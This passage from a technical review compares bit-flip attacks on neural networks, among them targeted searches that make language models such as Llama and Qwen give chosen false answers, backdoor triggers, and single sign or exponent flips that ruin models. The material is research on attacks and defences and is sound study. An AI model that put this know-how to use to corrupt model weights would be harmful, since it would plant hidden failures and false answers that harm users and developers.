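A gradient accurately predicts the change in loss only when the change to a parameter is small, and flipping a high-order bit changes a parameter by a large amount. In earlier layers, the actual change in loss can differ greatly from the predicted change. T-BFA therefore tests one candidate flip per layer before choosing which one to make.

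Rakin and colleagues use the search for three goals: making the network assign all inputs to one class, making it assign inputs from one source class to a target class, and doing the same without changing the labels of other classes. They stop when more than 99.99% of the attacked inputs have the target label, or when the success rate has not changed for three rounds. To make ResNet-18 classify ImageNet images of hens as geese, the attack needed an average of 16.7 flips when it ignored the other classes and 27.3 when it tried to preserve their labels. The average rose from 9.3 to 40.3 in ResNet-34, and from 13 to 45.3 in MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones. The counts for the third goal varied a lot between runs.

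### The four methods on the same networks

Rakin and colleagues compare T-BFA's 12.2 bit flips on CIFAR-10 with 198 for GDA and more than 2,565 for FSA, and conclude that T-BFA needs 16 and 210 times fewer. However, the GDA and FSA figures come from the original papers, which attacked full-precision networks and counted changed parameters rather than bit flips. *A Survey of Bit-Flip Attacks on Deep Neural Network* (2023) also notes that Liu and colleagues do not say that they flip bits. Each changed parameter needs at least one bit flip, so counting bits for all three attacks could only have widened the gap, but the networks and the attacked inputs also differed.

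Bai and colleagues compared all four methods more fairly by running them on the same quantized networks and counting bit flips each time. They used GDA with trimming and the l0 version of FSA. They also retrained the last layer without limiting the change, which they call fine-tuning. The table gives the average number of flips.

| Method | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 8-bit | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 4-bit | ResNet-18, ImageNet, 8-bit | ResNet-18, ImageNet, 4-bit |
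|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1,508 | 392 | 277,424 | 135,855 |
| FSA | 186 | 77 | 441 | 158 |
| GDA | 26.8 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| T-BFA | 9.9 | 8.8 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Bai and colleagues | 5.6 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

T-BFA needed about a third as many flips as GDA on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. On ImageNet it needed more flips than GDA and succeeded on only about 80% of the images. The other results in the table all have success rates of at least 97.9%. T-BFA's task is harder because the attack is meant to change the network's predictions for a whole source class instead of a single image.

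GDA's simple trimming also needed only about a seventh as many flips as FSA's more sophisticated algorithm on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, and a twenty-fourth as many on ImageNet. GDA had the advantage of not having to preserve the classification of other inputs. Quantization probably helped too, because rounding removes many small changes without any search. If a weight starts at a value the format can store, any change smaller than half a step disappears when the attacker rounds the result.

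Fine-tuning, FSA and GDA choose new parameter values, and the binary encoding of those values determines the number of bit flips. Their flip counts fell by between 38% and 74% when weights were stored in 4 bits instead of 8. T-BFA and the method of Bai and colleagues choose which bits to flip, and their counts hardly changed. An attack that changes few parameters can therefore require many bit flips, and the number depends on the storage format.

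### Searches for language models

As of 2026, these four methods are mainly of historical interest. Evans and Tanner's exact formula can replace a penalised search for the smallest l2 change to a single layer, although this change is usually dense. To make only a few changes, recent attacks search for individual bits to change, and many of them target language models with billions of parameters.

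TFL, published by Guo and colleagues in 2026, makes a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. It is a descendant of the greedy search. Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the false answer's keywords, so the other words in the response do not count. In each round, it scores every weight by

$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|\times\max_{b}\,|\Delta w_b|$$

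where $\Delta w_b$ is the change that flipping bit b would cause. A flip is allowed only if the new weight stays between the smallest and largest weights already in that layer. This rule excludes the enormous values that a flipped exponent bit can produce. It also removes most of the difference between number formats. TFL needed 13 flips for an 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B and 14 for the BF16 version, 4 and 3 for Qwen3-8B, and 7 in both formats for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

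Scoring every weight of Qwen3-8B could take months. TFL therefore sorts each layer's weights by gradient and multiplies each gradient by the largest change that any flip in the layer could cause, which gives an upper limit on the weight's score. Once this limit falls below the hundredth-best score found so far, the search skips the layer's remaining weights because none of them can make the shortlist.

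The second stage tests the 100 shortlisted flips. For each, TFL calculates the relative fall in the attack loss and subtracts the relative damage on unrelated material, measured as either a drop in accuracy on a general-knowledge test or a rise in loss on Wikipedia text. It makes the flip with the largest difference and starts the next round, up to 50 flips. T-BFA's third goal also includes a loss on kept inputs, but TFL measures the damage from each actual flip instead of using the gradient of such a loss to build the shortlist.

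The number of flips depends heily on the answer the attacker wants. To make Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first US president, TFL needed one flip. For "Sakiko", an unrelated Japanese name, it needed eight. Making the model name Chimborazo, a real mountain, instead of Everest as the highest mountain took three flips, while the invented "Mount Anon" took 14. The unrelated answers started with a much higher loss: 15.39 for "Sakiko" against 7.50 for Harrison, and 14.09 for "Mount Anon" against 3.88 for Chimborazo. The margin plays a similar role in a classifier, where a target class further below the top-scoring class needs a larger change.

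TFL also does not always find the fewest possible flips. Guo and colleagues varied how much of the DeepSeek model the search could change. It needed 7 flips when limited to the final layer, which turns the model's activations into logits for the next token. It needed 36 with the last quarter of the model and 9 with the whole model. The larger searches could have used the same 7 flips, but a greedy search chooses each flip without considering later ones, so a promising early flip elsewhere can lead it away from the shorter solution. When Guo and colleagues removed the penalty for damage to unrelated tasks, the search over the whole model failed to produce the target answers within 50 flips.

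## Does changing more parameters cost more accuracy?

Changing more parameters does not reliably reduce accuracy further when an attacker tries to preserve the model's predictions on inputs other than the targets. The accuracy loss depends on how far the changes move the logits for those other inputs. An attacker can limit this movement by choosing suitable weights to change or by including in the search some inputs whose predictions should stay the same. Both methods can increase the number of changed parameters.

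### The side effect on another input

In the last layer, the side effect follows from the same algebra as the attack. Take another input with activations z′ and subtract its source logit from its target logit, where source and target are the attacked input's two classes. A change that closes a margin of m for the attacked input also shifts this difference:

- The smallest l2 change shifts it by $m\,(z\cdot z')/\lVert z\rVert^2$.
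- A change to the single weight on activation j shifts it by $m\,z'_j/z_j$.
- A change to a bias shifts it by m, whatever the input.

In the earlier worked example, the attacked input had activations (3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0) and a margin of 4. The table shows the shift for two other inputs.

| Change | Parameters changed | l2 norm | Shift for (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 3) | Shift for (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
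| Smallest l2 change | 10 | 0.707 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| One weight, on the activation of 3 | 1 | 1.333 | 0 | 4 |
| One bias | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The one-weight change has no effect on the output for the first input, whose activation at that weight is zero. It shifts the output for the second input almost twice as far as the ten-weight change does. The bias change also alters only one parameter, but it shifts the outputs for both inputs by the full 4.

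Neither weight change is always better across many inputs. If every activation has the same average μ, the average shift is 2μ for the smallest l2 change and 1.33μ for the one-weight change. Under this assumption, the one-weight change never has the larger average shift with ReLU activations, because they are never negative. But its shift varies more between inputs. If the activations vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, the shift has a standard deviation of σ for the l2 change and 1.33σ for the one-weight change. An input's label changes only if the shift exceeds that input's margin, so a few large shifts can reduce accuracy more than many small ones.

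Requiring the logits for some inputs to stay the same can reduce the damage, even when the resulting change alters more weights and has a larger l2 norm. If the attacker requires this for the second input, the smallest l2 change alters 12 weights instead of 10, and its norm rises from 0.707 to 1.006. The shift for the second input is then zero, and the shift for the first falls from 0.75 to 0.15. A sparse change that adds 2 to the target row's weight on the activation with value 2 also closes the margin. It affects neither input because that activation is zero for both.

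### More kept inputs, much less damage

Zhao and colleagues measured how the accuracy loss from FSA depends on the number of kept images. They attacked the last layer of two networks with the same architecture, one for MNIST (99.5% test accuracy before the attack) and one for CIFAR-10 (79.5%). The table gives the test accuracy after the attack for 1, 4 and 16 attacked images. Its first column gives the total number of attacked and kept images.

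| Images in all | MNIST, 1 attacked | MNIST, 4 | MNIST, 16 | CIFAR-10, 1 attacked | CIFAR-10, 4 | CIFAR-10, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.2% | 64.7% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 44.9% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 96.9% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 67.5% | 55.8% | 31.5% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 95.4% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| 500 | 98.6% | 97.8% | 95.9% | 78.5% | 76.2% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

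With 16 attacked images, the MNIST network lost almost 70 points of accuracy when 34 images were kept and 2.6 points when 984 were kept. Small differences between neighbouring entries may be due to chance, since accuracy sometimes falls slightly as the number of kept images rises.

With only a few attacked MNIST images, keeping more images also tended to lower the number of parameters that FSA changed. Accuracy was higher when fewer parameters changed, but the extra kept images could have caused both. On CIFAR-10, a harder case, the number of changed parameters no longer fell as more images were kept, but accuracy with 16 attacked images still rose from 35.4% to 76.4%. Zhao and colleagues explain that FSA has to change almost all of the last layer's parameters when it attacks many images. Changing nearly the whole layer can therefore lower accuracy by 44 points or by 3, depending on the parameter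 values that the search finds.

Fifty images do little to determine those values. Their labels put 450 constraints on the 2,010 parameters of the MNIST network's last layer, and many settings that satisfy them would misclassify most other images. A search that stayed close to the original weights would avoid most such settings even without kept images. The 2018 attack by Liao and colleagues took tiny steps and had no kept images in its loss, and it lowered an MNIST network's accuracy by only 0.35 points on average with one attacked digit. FSA lowered accuracy by 14.3 points with 49 kept images. The networks differed, but the comparison suggests that FSA's very large changes caused much of its accuracy loss.

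### The limit of about ten images

The accuracy figures for 16 attacked images look better than they should, because FSA did not succeed on all of them. Its success rate was almost 100% when it attacked fewer than ten images. With more images, it succeeded on only about ten, however many it attacked. Zhao and colleagues interpret this limit as the network's tolerance for hidden faults.

The limit probably comes more from the search than from the network, at least when there are few images. The last layer's weights can in principle set the logits of up to 200 images independently, so they should be able to give 16 attacked images their target labels and preserve the labels of 34 others. However, FSA adds up the losses on all the images, so a step that helps the attacked images can raise the total if it harms enough of the others. The independence argument doesn't apply to 1,000 images, and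 the weights may be unable to produce all the desired labels at once.

### GDA against FSA

For one attacked image, Zhao and colleagues report that FSA lost 0.8 points of accuracy on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, while GDA lost 3.86 and 2.35 points in the best case. However, FSA had 999 kept images, and GDA uses none. With 49 kept images, FSA lost 14.3 points on MNIST and 21.8 on CIFAR-10, far more than GDA. With 199, it still lost 7.2 points on CIFAR-10.

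The two CIFAR-10 losses also seem to come from different networks. Rakin and colleagues took GDA's results from the original paper by Liu and colleagues, and list an accuracy of 81.66% after the attack, which is higher than the 79.5% that Zhao and colleagues' network had before any attack.

Bai and colleagues' comparison on quantized networks is better controlled, although GDA was again the only method without kept inputs. They adapted GDA and FSA by including quantization in the training, and used the version of T-BFA designed to preserve the labels of other classes. Each cell below gives the average number of bit flips, then the accuracy loss in percentage points, for the 8-bit networks.

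| Method | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ImageNet | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1,508; 7.15 | 11,299; 8.89 | 277,424; 10.17 | 1,729,685; 11.23 |
| FSA | 186; 3.78 | 254; 4.40 | 441; 0.23 | 1,030; 0.03 |
| GDA | 26.8; 5.43 | 21.5; 7.69 | 18.5; 0.24 | 197; 0.02 |
| T-BFA | 9.9; 4.60 | 14.5; 3.37 | 24.6; 0.79 | 364; 0.22 |
| Bai and colleagues | 5.6; 3.96 | 7.4; 7.14 | 7.4; 0.09 | 69.9; 0.03 |

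Fine-tuning, which puts no limit on the change, flipped the most bits and lost the most accuracy on every network. Among the other four methods, the number of flipped bits was a poor predictor of accuracy loss. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, FSA flipped 24 times as many bits as GDA and lost almost exactly as much accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, the method of Bai and colleagues flipped the fewest bits but lost 7.14 points, while FSA flipped 34 times as many and lost 4.40.

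GDA lost more accuracy than FSA on both CIFAR-10 networks, despite flipping far fewer bits. Bai and colleagues attribute this to GDA not using kept inputs. Tests of their own method support this explanation. As they raised the number of kept inputs from 25 to 800 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, accuracy rose markedly up to about 200 inputs and changed little after that. They also trained a small network to sort points in a plane into four classes, then used three of the methods to attack one point. GDA drastically altered the boundaries between classes, especially around a class that was neither source nor target. Their own method mainly altered the boundary near the attacked point. FSA's boundaries looked about as good as those of their method, although FSA flipped ten times as many bits.

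The number of flipped bits can also be a poor guide to accuracy loss when comparing number formats. Fine-tuning flipped half as many bits on the 4-bit ImageNet ResNet-18 as on the 8-bit version, but accuracy fell by 51 points instead of 10. This is probably because the smallest possible change to a weight is about 18 times as large in a 4-bit layer as in an 8-bit one.

### Why the losses on ImageNet look so small

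Every method except fine-tuning reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, partly because ImageNet has so many classes. Its validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. The method of Bai and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.09 points, or about 45 correct answers. That is more than the roughly 35 images the network classified correctly in an average class before the attack.

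On CIFAR-10, the same method reduced ResNet-20's accuracy by 3.96 percentage points, or about 400 of the 10,000 test images. That is less than half of the roughly 920 images per class that the network classified correctly before the attack. Relative to class size, the attack did more damage on ImageNet, even though the loss in percentage points was 44 times smaller. Bai and colleagues do not report the losses by class, so the errors could be concentrated in the source and target classes or spread more widely. A user who often shows the network images from the source class could notice an attack that hardly affects overall accuracy.

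### One method with different numbers of flips

Attack methods differ in more than the number of changes they make, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that number. Bai and colleagues also varied the number of flips within their own method on the 8-bit ResNets, while keeping the success rate at 100%. On both datasets, accuracy rose with the number of flips up to a threshold, then fell.

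The initial rise makes sense because a few extra flips can cancel some of the damage done by the first ones. The later fall is harder to explain. If the search always found the best solution, raising the cap on the number of flips could not increase the combined loss, since the attacker could leave the extra bits unchanged. The search may have found worse solutions at higher caps, or it may have fitted the 128 or 512 kept inputs at the expense of others. Bai and colleagues also changed λ along with the cap, so the effect of the number of flips can't be separated from the effect of λ. They conclude that limiting the number of flips is essential for a stealthy attack. Their results support this above the threshold, but below it a stricter limit reduces accuracy.

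Piecewise clustering trains networks to resist bit flips by adding a penalty that discourages weights close to zero. All the attacks needed more flips against these networks, but the damage often hardly changed. The table compares ordinary training with piecewise clustering on the 8-bit ImageNet ResNet-18.

| Method | Flips, ordinary | Flips, resistant | Points lost, ordinary | Points lost, resistant |
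|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSA | 441 | 730 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| GDA | 18.5 | 108 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| T-BFA | 24.6 | 274 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Bai and colleagues | 7.4 | 51.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

T-BFA flipped 11 times as many bits on the resistant network, with practically the same accuracy loss. With GDA, the number of flips rose almost sixfold and the accuracy loss doubled. On CIFAR-10, the method of Bai and colleagues needed 18.9 flips instead of 5.6, and the accuracy loss fell slightly, from 3.96 to 3.71 points. If each flip changes the logits less, an attacker needs more flips for the same effect on the attacked input, but the accuracy loss on other inputs need not grow.

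### Harder tasks raise both numbers

In some experiments, the number of bit flips and the accuracy loss rise together because a harder task increases both. Bai and colleagues (2022) varied the size of a backdoor trigger on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. A larger trigger has more influence on the network's output, so the attacker needs to change less in the network. The network's accuracy before the attack was 92.16%.

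| Trigger size in pixels | Average flips | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 14.9 | 51.84% |
| 8 × 8 | 9.6 | 75.40% |
| 10 × 10 | 4.3 | 88.82% |
| 12 × 12 | 1.5 | 91.43% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.1 | 92.15% |

In this table, accuracy falls steeply as the number of flips rises, but the experiment does not show that removing some of the 14.9 flips would restore accuracy. The success rate was at least 95% for every trigger size, so the attacks with small triggers had to change the logits much more through the weights.

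Accuracy loss also varies between attacks with the same number of flips. With a 10 × 10 trigger, the attacks on four of the ten target classes each used five flips and left accuracy at 89.58%, 80.41%, 89.20% and 90.75%. The choice of bits matters even more when the attacker wants to reduce accuracy. In *Bit Flip Attack*, 13 chosen flips destroyed a ResNet-18's accuracy, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than 1%.

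### Moving a whole class

T-BFA makes a network misclassify a whole class of images instead of one image. In the best-known result of Rakin and colleagues, flipping 27 bits made an ImageNet ResNet-18 classify hens as geese and reduced its accuracy to 59.35%. The table gives their averages over three runs, with and without the loss term that preserves accuracy on other classes.

| Network | Accuracy before | Flips, unprotected | Accuracy, unprotected | Flips, protected | Accuracy, protected |
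|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.23% | 16.7 | 32.13% | 27.3 | 59.48% |
| ResNet-34 | 75.5% | 9.3 | 23.74% | 40.3 | 58.33% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.01% | 13 | 1.19% | 45.3 | 33.99% |

On all three networks, the attack that flipped more bits preserved more accuracy. On ResNet-34, it flipped over four times as many bits and preserved more than twice as much accuracy. Each comparison kept the network, search and attacked class the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that extra changes can repair side effects.

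Protecting the other classes does not always preserve accuracy. On a 4-bit ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, it raised the average number of bit flips from 4 to 16.4, but accuracy rose only from 11.54% to 12.79%. The 8-bit version kept 80.3% accuracy with 4.4 flips. Rakin and colleagues tested only one pair of classes here, and others could behave differently. In their wider tests on an 8-bit ResNet-20, average accuracy after a protected attack ranged from 31.3% to 88.3% depending on the pair, although most pairs needed fewer than ten flips.

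Even the protected attack on ResNet-18 lost almost ten points, a lot for an attack on one class in a thousand. In Bai and colleagues' test on an 8-bit ResNet-18, the protected version of T-BFA needed a similar number of flips, 24.6, but lost only 0.79 points. One likely reason is that Bai and colleagues supplied 512 samples as kept inputs, while Rakin and colleagues used 25 images from other classes. The runs also used different target classes, and T-BFA succeeded on only 79.3% of the images in Bai and colleagues' test, so the kept inputs may not explain the whole difference.

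Rakin and colleagues conclude that T-BFA beats GDA and FSA on both accuracy and the number of flips. They compare CIFAR-10 accuracies of 88.3% after T-BFA, 81.66% after GDA and 76.4% after FSA. However, the networks started from different accuracies. T-BFA's network fell from 91.9%, a loss of 3.6 points, and FSA's fell from 79.5%, a loss of 3.1. If the GDA figure comes from the experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, GDA lost 2.35 points, and T-BFA lost the most of the three. The 88.3% is also the best result among T-BFA's class pairs. These figures do not show that T-BFA is a worse method, because it had the hardest task, moving a whole class of inputs to another class.

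In the same comparison, the single bias attack changed one parameter and left an accuracy of 60%, lower than GDA, FSA or T-BFA did. Accuracy drops this way, as the side-effect formula suggests, because changing a bias shifts every input equally.

### Targeted attacks on language models

Guo and colleagues tested the damage from TFL, their targeted attack on language models, by evaluating the attacked models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and trivia. Their tables do not include scores for the unmodified models, so the results show which attacks did more damage, but not how far each model's scores fell.

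Guo and colleagues ran TFL with and without its check for damage to unrelated material. The table lists the number of flips, then the mathematics and trivia scores.

| Model and layers searched | With damage check | Without damage check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, final layer | 13 flips; 65%, 36% | 11 flips; 63%, 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | 4 flips; 0%, 6% | 9 flips; 0%, 0% |
| DeepSeek 14B, final layer | 7 flips; 65%, 52% | 11 flips; 38%, 22% |
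| DeepSeek 14B, all layers | 9 flips; 62%, 51% | failed after 50 flips; 4%, 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, final layer | 4 flips; 81%, 48% | 4 flips; 81%, 48% |
| Qwen3-8B, all layers | 4 flips; 85%, 49% | 3 flips; 74%, 57% |

The Llama results are the clearest case of fewer changes doing more harm. Four flips chosen from the whole model reduced Llama's mathematics score to zero, while 13 flips in the final layer left it at 65%. A change in an earlier layer passes through all the later ones, so it can disturb much more of the model's computation. In Qwen3-8B, however, four-flip attacks did similar damage whether or not the search covered the earlier layers.

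The damage check did not always increase the number of flips. In the DeepSeek model's final layer, it reduced the number from 11 to 7 and preserved far more of the model's ability. In a greedy search, an early flip that damages the model can make later flips less effective, so avoiding damage can also make the attack easier.

Less plausible false answers needed more flips and did more damage. To make Qwen3-8B give the related answers, "Harrison" and "Chimborazo", TFL flipped four bits in the final layer. The model then scored 81% in mathematics and 48% in trivia. With the unrelated answers, "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon", TFL needed 32 flips, and the scores fell to 60% and 32%. As with the small backdoor triggers, the harder task could explain both the extra flips and the lower scores. When Guo and colleagues let TFL choose bits from the whole model, it needed 21 flips to produce the same unrelated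 answers, and the scores were 78% and 49%, close to those for the related answers.

A less efficient search can also make more flips without doing much more damage. When Guo and colleagues replaced TFL's score for each weight with the gradient alone, the number of flips in Llama's final layer rose from 13 to 41. The mathematics score fell from 65% to 57%, but the trivia score rose from 36% to 38%, and reading comprehension was almost unchanged. In the DeepSeek model, however, the same replacement raised the number of flips from 7 to 20 and lowered the trivia score from 52% to 18%.

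## How few changes can ruin a network, and how many can it absorb?

An attacker can ruin some networks by flipping a single bit. Yet engineers routinely round a network's weights, which changes nearly all of them, and lose almost no accuracy.

### One bit in a floating-point weight

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped single bits in 19 image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In eight small MNIST networks, they flipped every bit of every parameter, one at a time, and measured the accuracy each time. The same test on an ImageNet VGG-16 would have taken about 942 days, so in each ImageNet network they tested one bit in each of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters. They call a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits removes more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. In 18 of the 19 networks, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable.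 In most networks, at least one single-bit flip removed more than 90% of the accuracy.

Almost all the damage comes from flipped exponent bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Flipping a bit in the middle of the mantissa changes 0.15625 to 0.15625828, while flipping the highest exponent bit makes the number enormous, as in the earlier BF16 example. A neuron that uses this weight then produces an output so large that the other neurons' outputs have almost no effect.

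In the five networks where Hong and colleagues compared bit flips in both directions, every damaging flip turned a 0 into a 1. Turning an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only shrinks the weight, which does about as much harm as deleting it. The highest exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, so flipping that bit to 1 can greatly enlarge nearly every weight in a trained network.

Only about half of the parameters are vulnerable, because ReLU blocks the effect of most of the others. A huge negative weight usually gives its neuron a huge negative input, which ReLU turns into zero. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in one MNIST network with PReLU, which lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable parameters rose from 50% to 99%.

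A flip at a random position is much less dangerous, because most of a weight's 32 bits hardly matter. For the ImageNet VGG-16, Hong and colleagues put the chance of serious damage at 1.3% or more for one random flip, and at 42% for a flip of the highest exponent bit in a random weight.

### Networks stored in 8 bits

The share of vulnerable parameters in a small MNIST network fell from 49% to zero when Hong and colleagues stored each parameter in 8 bits, which limits how far one bit flip can move a weight.

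A few well-chosen bit flips can still easily ruin larger 8-bit networks. *Bit Flip Attack* uses the greedy search described earlier to raise the loss as much as possible with each flip. The table gives the median number of flips, over five runs, that brought ImageNet accuracy below 0.2%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%.

| Network | Accuracy before | Bits in the weights | Flips needed |
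|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.1% | 489 million | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 94 million | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.1% | 174 million | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 204 million | 11 |

Storing weights in fewer than 8 bits gave no clear further protection. On CIFAR-10, the median for ResNet-20 was 10 flips with 8-bit weights and 7 with 4-bit weights. For ResNet-56, the medians were 18 and 21, respectively.

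Even these counts are not minimums, because the damage depends on which bits the search finds. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* compares several searches on an 8-bit ResNet-50. The best single-bit flips found by three of them, including the greedy search, removed between 5.5% and 7.7% of the network's accuracy. A fourth search found one that removed 99.4%.

The damage also depends on which layer is changed. When the greedy search could flip bits only in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 VGG-16, 20 flips reduced accuracy to 10.06%, about the level of random guessing. Accuracy was still 84.61% when the 20 flips were restricted to the last layer instead. As with the flips in Llama's earlier layers, an early error can grow as it passes through the network. But in ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, the search spread its flips fairly evenly over the network.

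### Flipping the sign of a large weight

The search that found the ruinous flip in ResNet-50 looks only at sign bits. Flipping the sign of a weight θ changes it by −2θ. After training, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the effect of a small change depends mainly on the curvature H, which measures how sharply the loss bends as that weight moves:

$$\Delta\text{loss}\approx\tfrac12 H(2\theta)^2=2H\theta^2$$

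If the curvature is similar for all the weights, flipping the signs of the largest ones does the most damage. The simplest version of the attack therefore flips the largest weights in the first ten layers, without using any data or running the network. A stronger version also runs one forward and one backward pass on a random input, and uses the gradients to estimate how much each weight matters.

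Ten such flips made 43 of 48 ImageNet networks lose more than 60% of their accuracy. Even 100,000 random sign flips caused no consistent loss in many of these networks. The attack also works on object detectors. In one, a single sign flip reduced average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1, from 0.38 to 0.01.

Restricting the search to early layers is crucial for ShuffleNetV2, a compact network whose largest weights are in its later layers. The table shows the share of its accuracy that ShuffleNetV2 lost in the attack.

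| Layers searched | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13% | 0.15% | 0.24% | 0.39% |
| First ten | 93.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| First only | 59.5% | 53.7% | 82.4% | 88.5% |
| Last ten | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

The search over all layers picks the largest weights in the network, so its changes are at least as large as those made when the search is limited to the first ten layers. Yet a single flip chosen from the first ten layers did over 700 times as much damage as a single flip chosen from all layers.

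The second flip in the first layer reduced the damage from 59.5% to 53.7%, so extra changes can reverse some of the damage. This can happen within a filter, the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image. Suppose an edge-detecting filter has weights of 2 and −2 on neighbouring pixels, both of value 0.5. Flipping the first sign changes the filter's output by −2 × 2 × 0.5 = −2. Flipping the second changes it by +2, which cancels the first error. To avoid this, the attack flips at most one weight per filter.

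These results seem to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found sign flips harmless. They reasoned that most weights lie between −1 and 1, so a sign flip moves a weight by at most about 2. But they never tested sign bits in their ImageNet networks, where the later attack did most of its damage. Their reasoning also rests only on how far the weight moves, which the ShuffleNetV2 results show is a poor guide to the damage.

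### A few flips in a language model

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* also tests three language models on 50 competition mathematics problems. The table compares sign flips chosen by the attack with random ones, both in the models' first five blocks (groups of layers). It shows results for whichever version of the attack needed fewer flips.

| Model | Accuracy before | After chosen flips | After random flips |
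|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 78% | 0% (2 flips) | 70% (27 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 4% (28 flips) | 80% (100 flips) |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 94% | 0% (17 flips) | 92% (100 flips) |

With 50 problems, each answer is worth two points, so the losses after random flips equal one to four answers. The collapse after chosen flips is far too large to be chance. The damaged Qwen3-30B repeated the same sentence over and over rather than making subtle mathematical errors.

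Two flips are surprisingly few for this model because it is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks (experts). The two flipped weights belong to different experts, so many tokens never pass through either. The damage probably spreads because later tokens draw on the internal representations of earlier ones, so one corrupted token can corrupt later ones. In a separate test with a flipped exponent bit, the damaged expert processed part of the prompt but none of the first few tokens of the answer, yet the answer was gibberish from its first token.

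The early layers are not always the weakest point. In Qwen3-4B, flipping the 30 largest weights in the first five blocks reduced accuracy by only 2.3%, while flipping the 14 largest weights in the whole model reduced it to zero. In Qwen3-30B, restricting the same method to the first five blocks made it more effective, and it needed two flips instead of the seven it needed when choosing from all layers.

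Exponent flips are even more destructive. Flipping the highest exponent bit can make a weight 10³⁸ times larger, and a change that large to almost any weight ruins the model. One chosen flip of this bit reduced all three models to 0% accuracy. A single random flip of it reduced Qwen3-30B to 6%, so the choice of weight made little difference.

With 8-bit weights, the choice matters greatly. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) took the 64 highest-ranked bits from each of five search methods and flipped them one at a time. The table shows how many of the 64 flips removed at least a tenth of a model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

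| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flips, by weight size | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign flips, with one pass | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| GDF | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| Greedy search from *Bit Flip Attack* | 4 | 5 | 45 |

Every attack in this table flips exactly one bit, yet the number of damaging flips ranges from none to all 64. The comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the methods search for bits to flip together, and a bit that does little by itself may still be useful in a group.

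Accuracy also understates the harm to Llama-2-7B. The model scored only 47.1% before the attack, and random guessing would give about 25%, so a model reduced to guessing would lose just 47% of its accuracy. Only one of AttentionBreaker's 64 flips reduced the model's accuracy by half or more, but 61 of them raised its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 8.43 to above 1,000.

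Flipping bits at the same positions also damages related models. Wang and colleagues tested this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, that other developers had built on these language models. They did not search for new positions, even though further training can change the weights. Together, AttentionBreaker's 64 flips reduced each Llama-based model's accuracy on image questions by at least half.

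Gemma-2-2B was the least affected of the three language models. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in its largest activations partly explain this, but they did not test it.

### Weights on heavily used channels

The effect of changing a weight depends on the activation it multiplies, as in the earlier last-layer examples. In language models, a few channels (positions in the activation vector) regularly carry much larger values than the rest. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) found a channel in the small model OPT-125M that reaches about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flip therefore changes the layer's output at least 30 times as much on that channel as on its neighbours.

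They traced some failures caused by random flips to individual bits and confirmed, in each of three models, one bit that ruins the model when flipped. All three are sign bits of 8-bit weights.

| Model | Perplexity before | After one flip | Rank of the channel by largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 1st of 3,584 |

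Three random weights would be very unlikely to all rank this high, but three cases are too few to show that every ruinous bit is on such a channel.

### Millions of harmless changes

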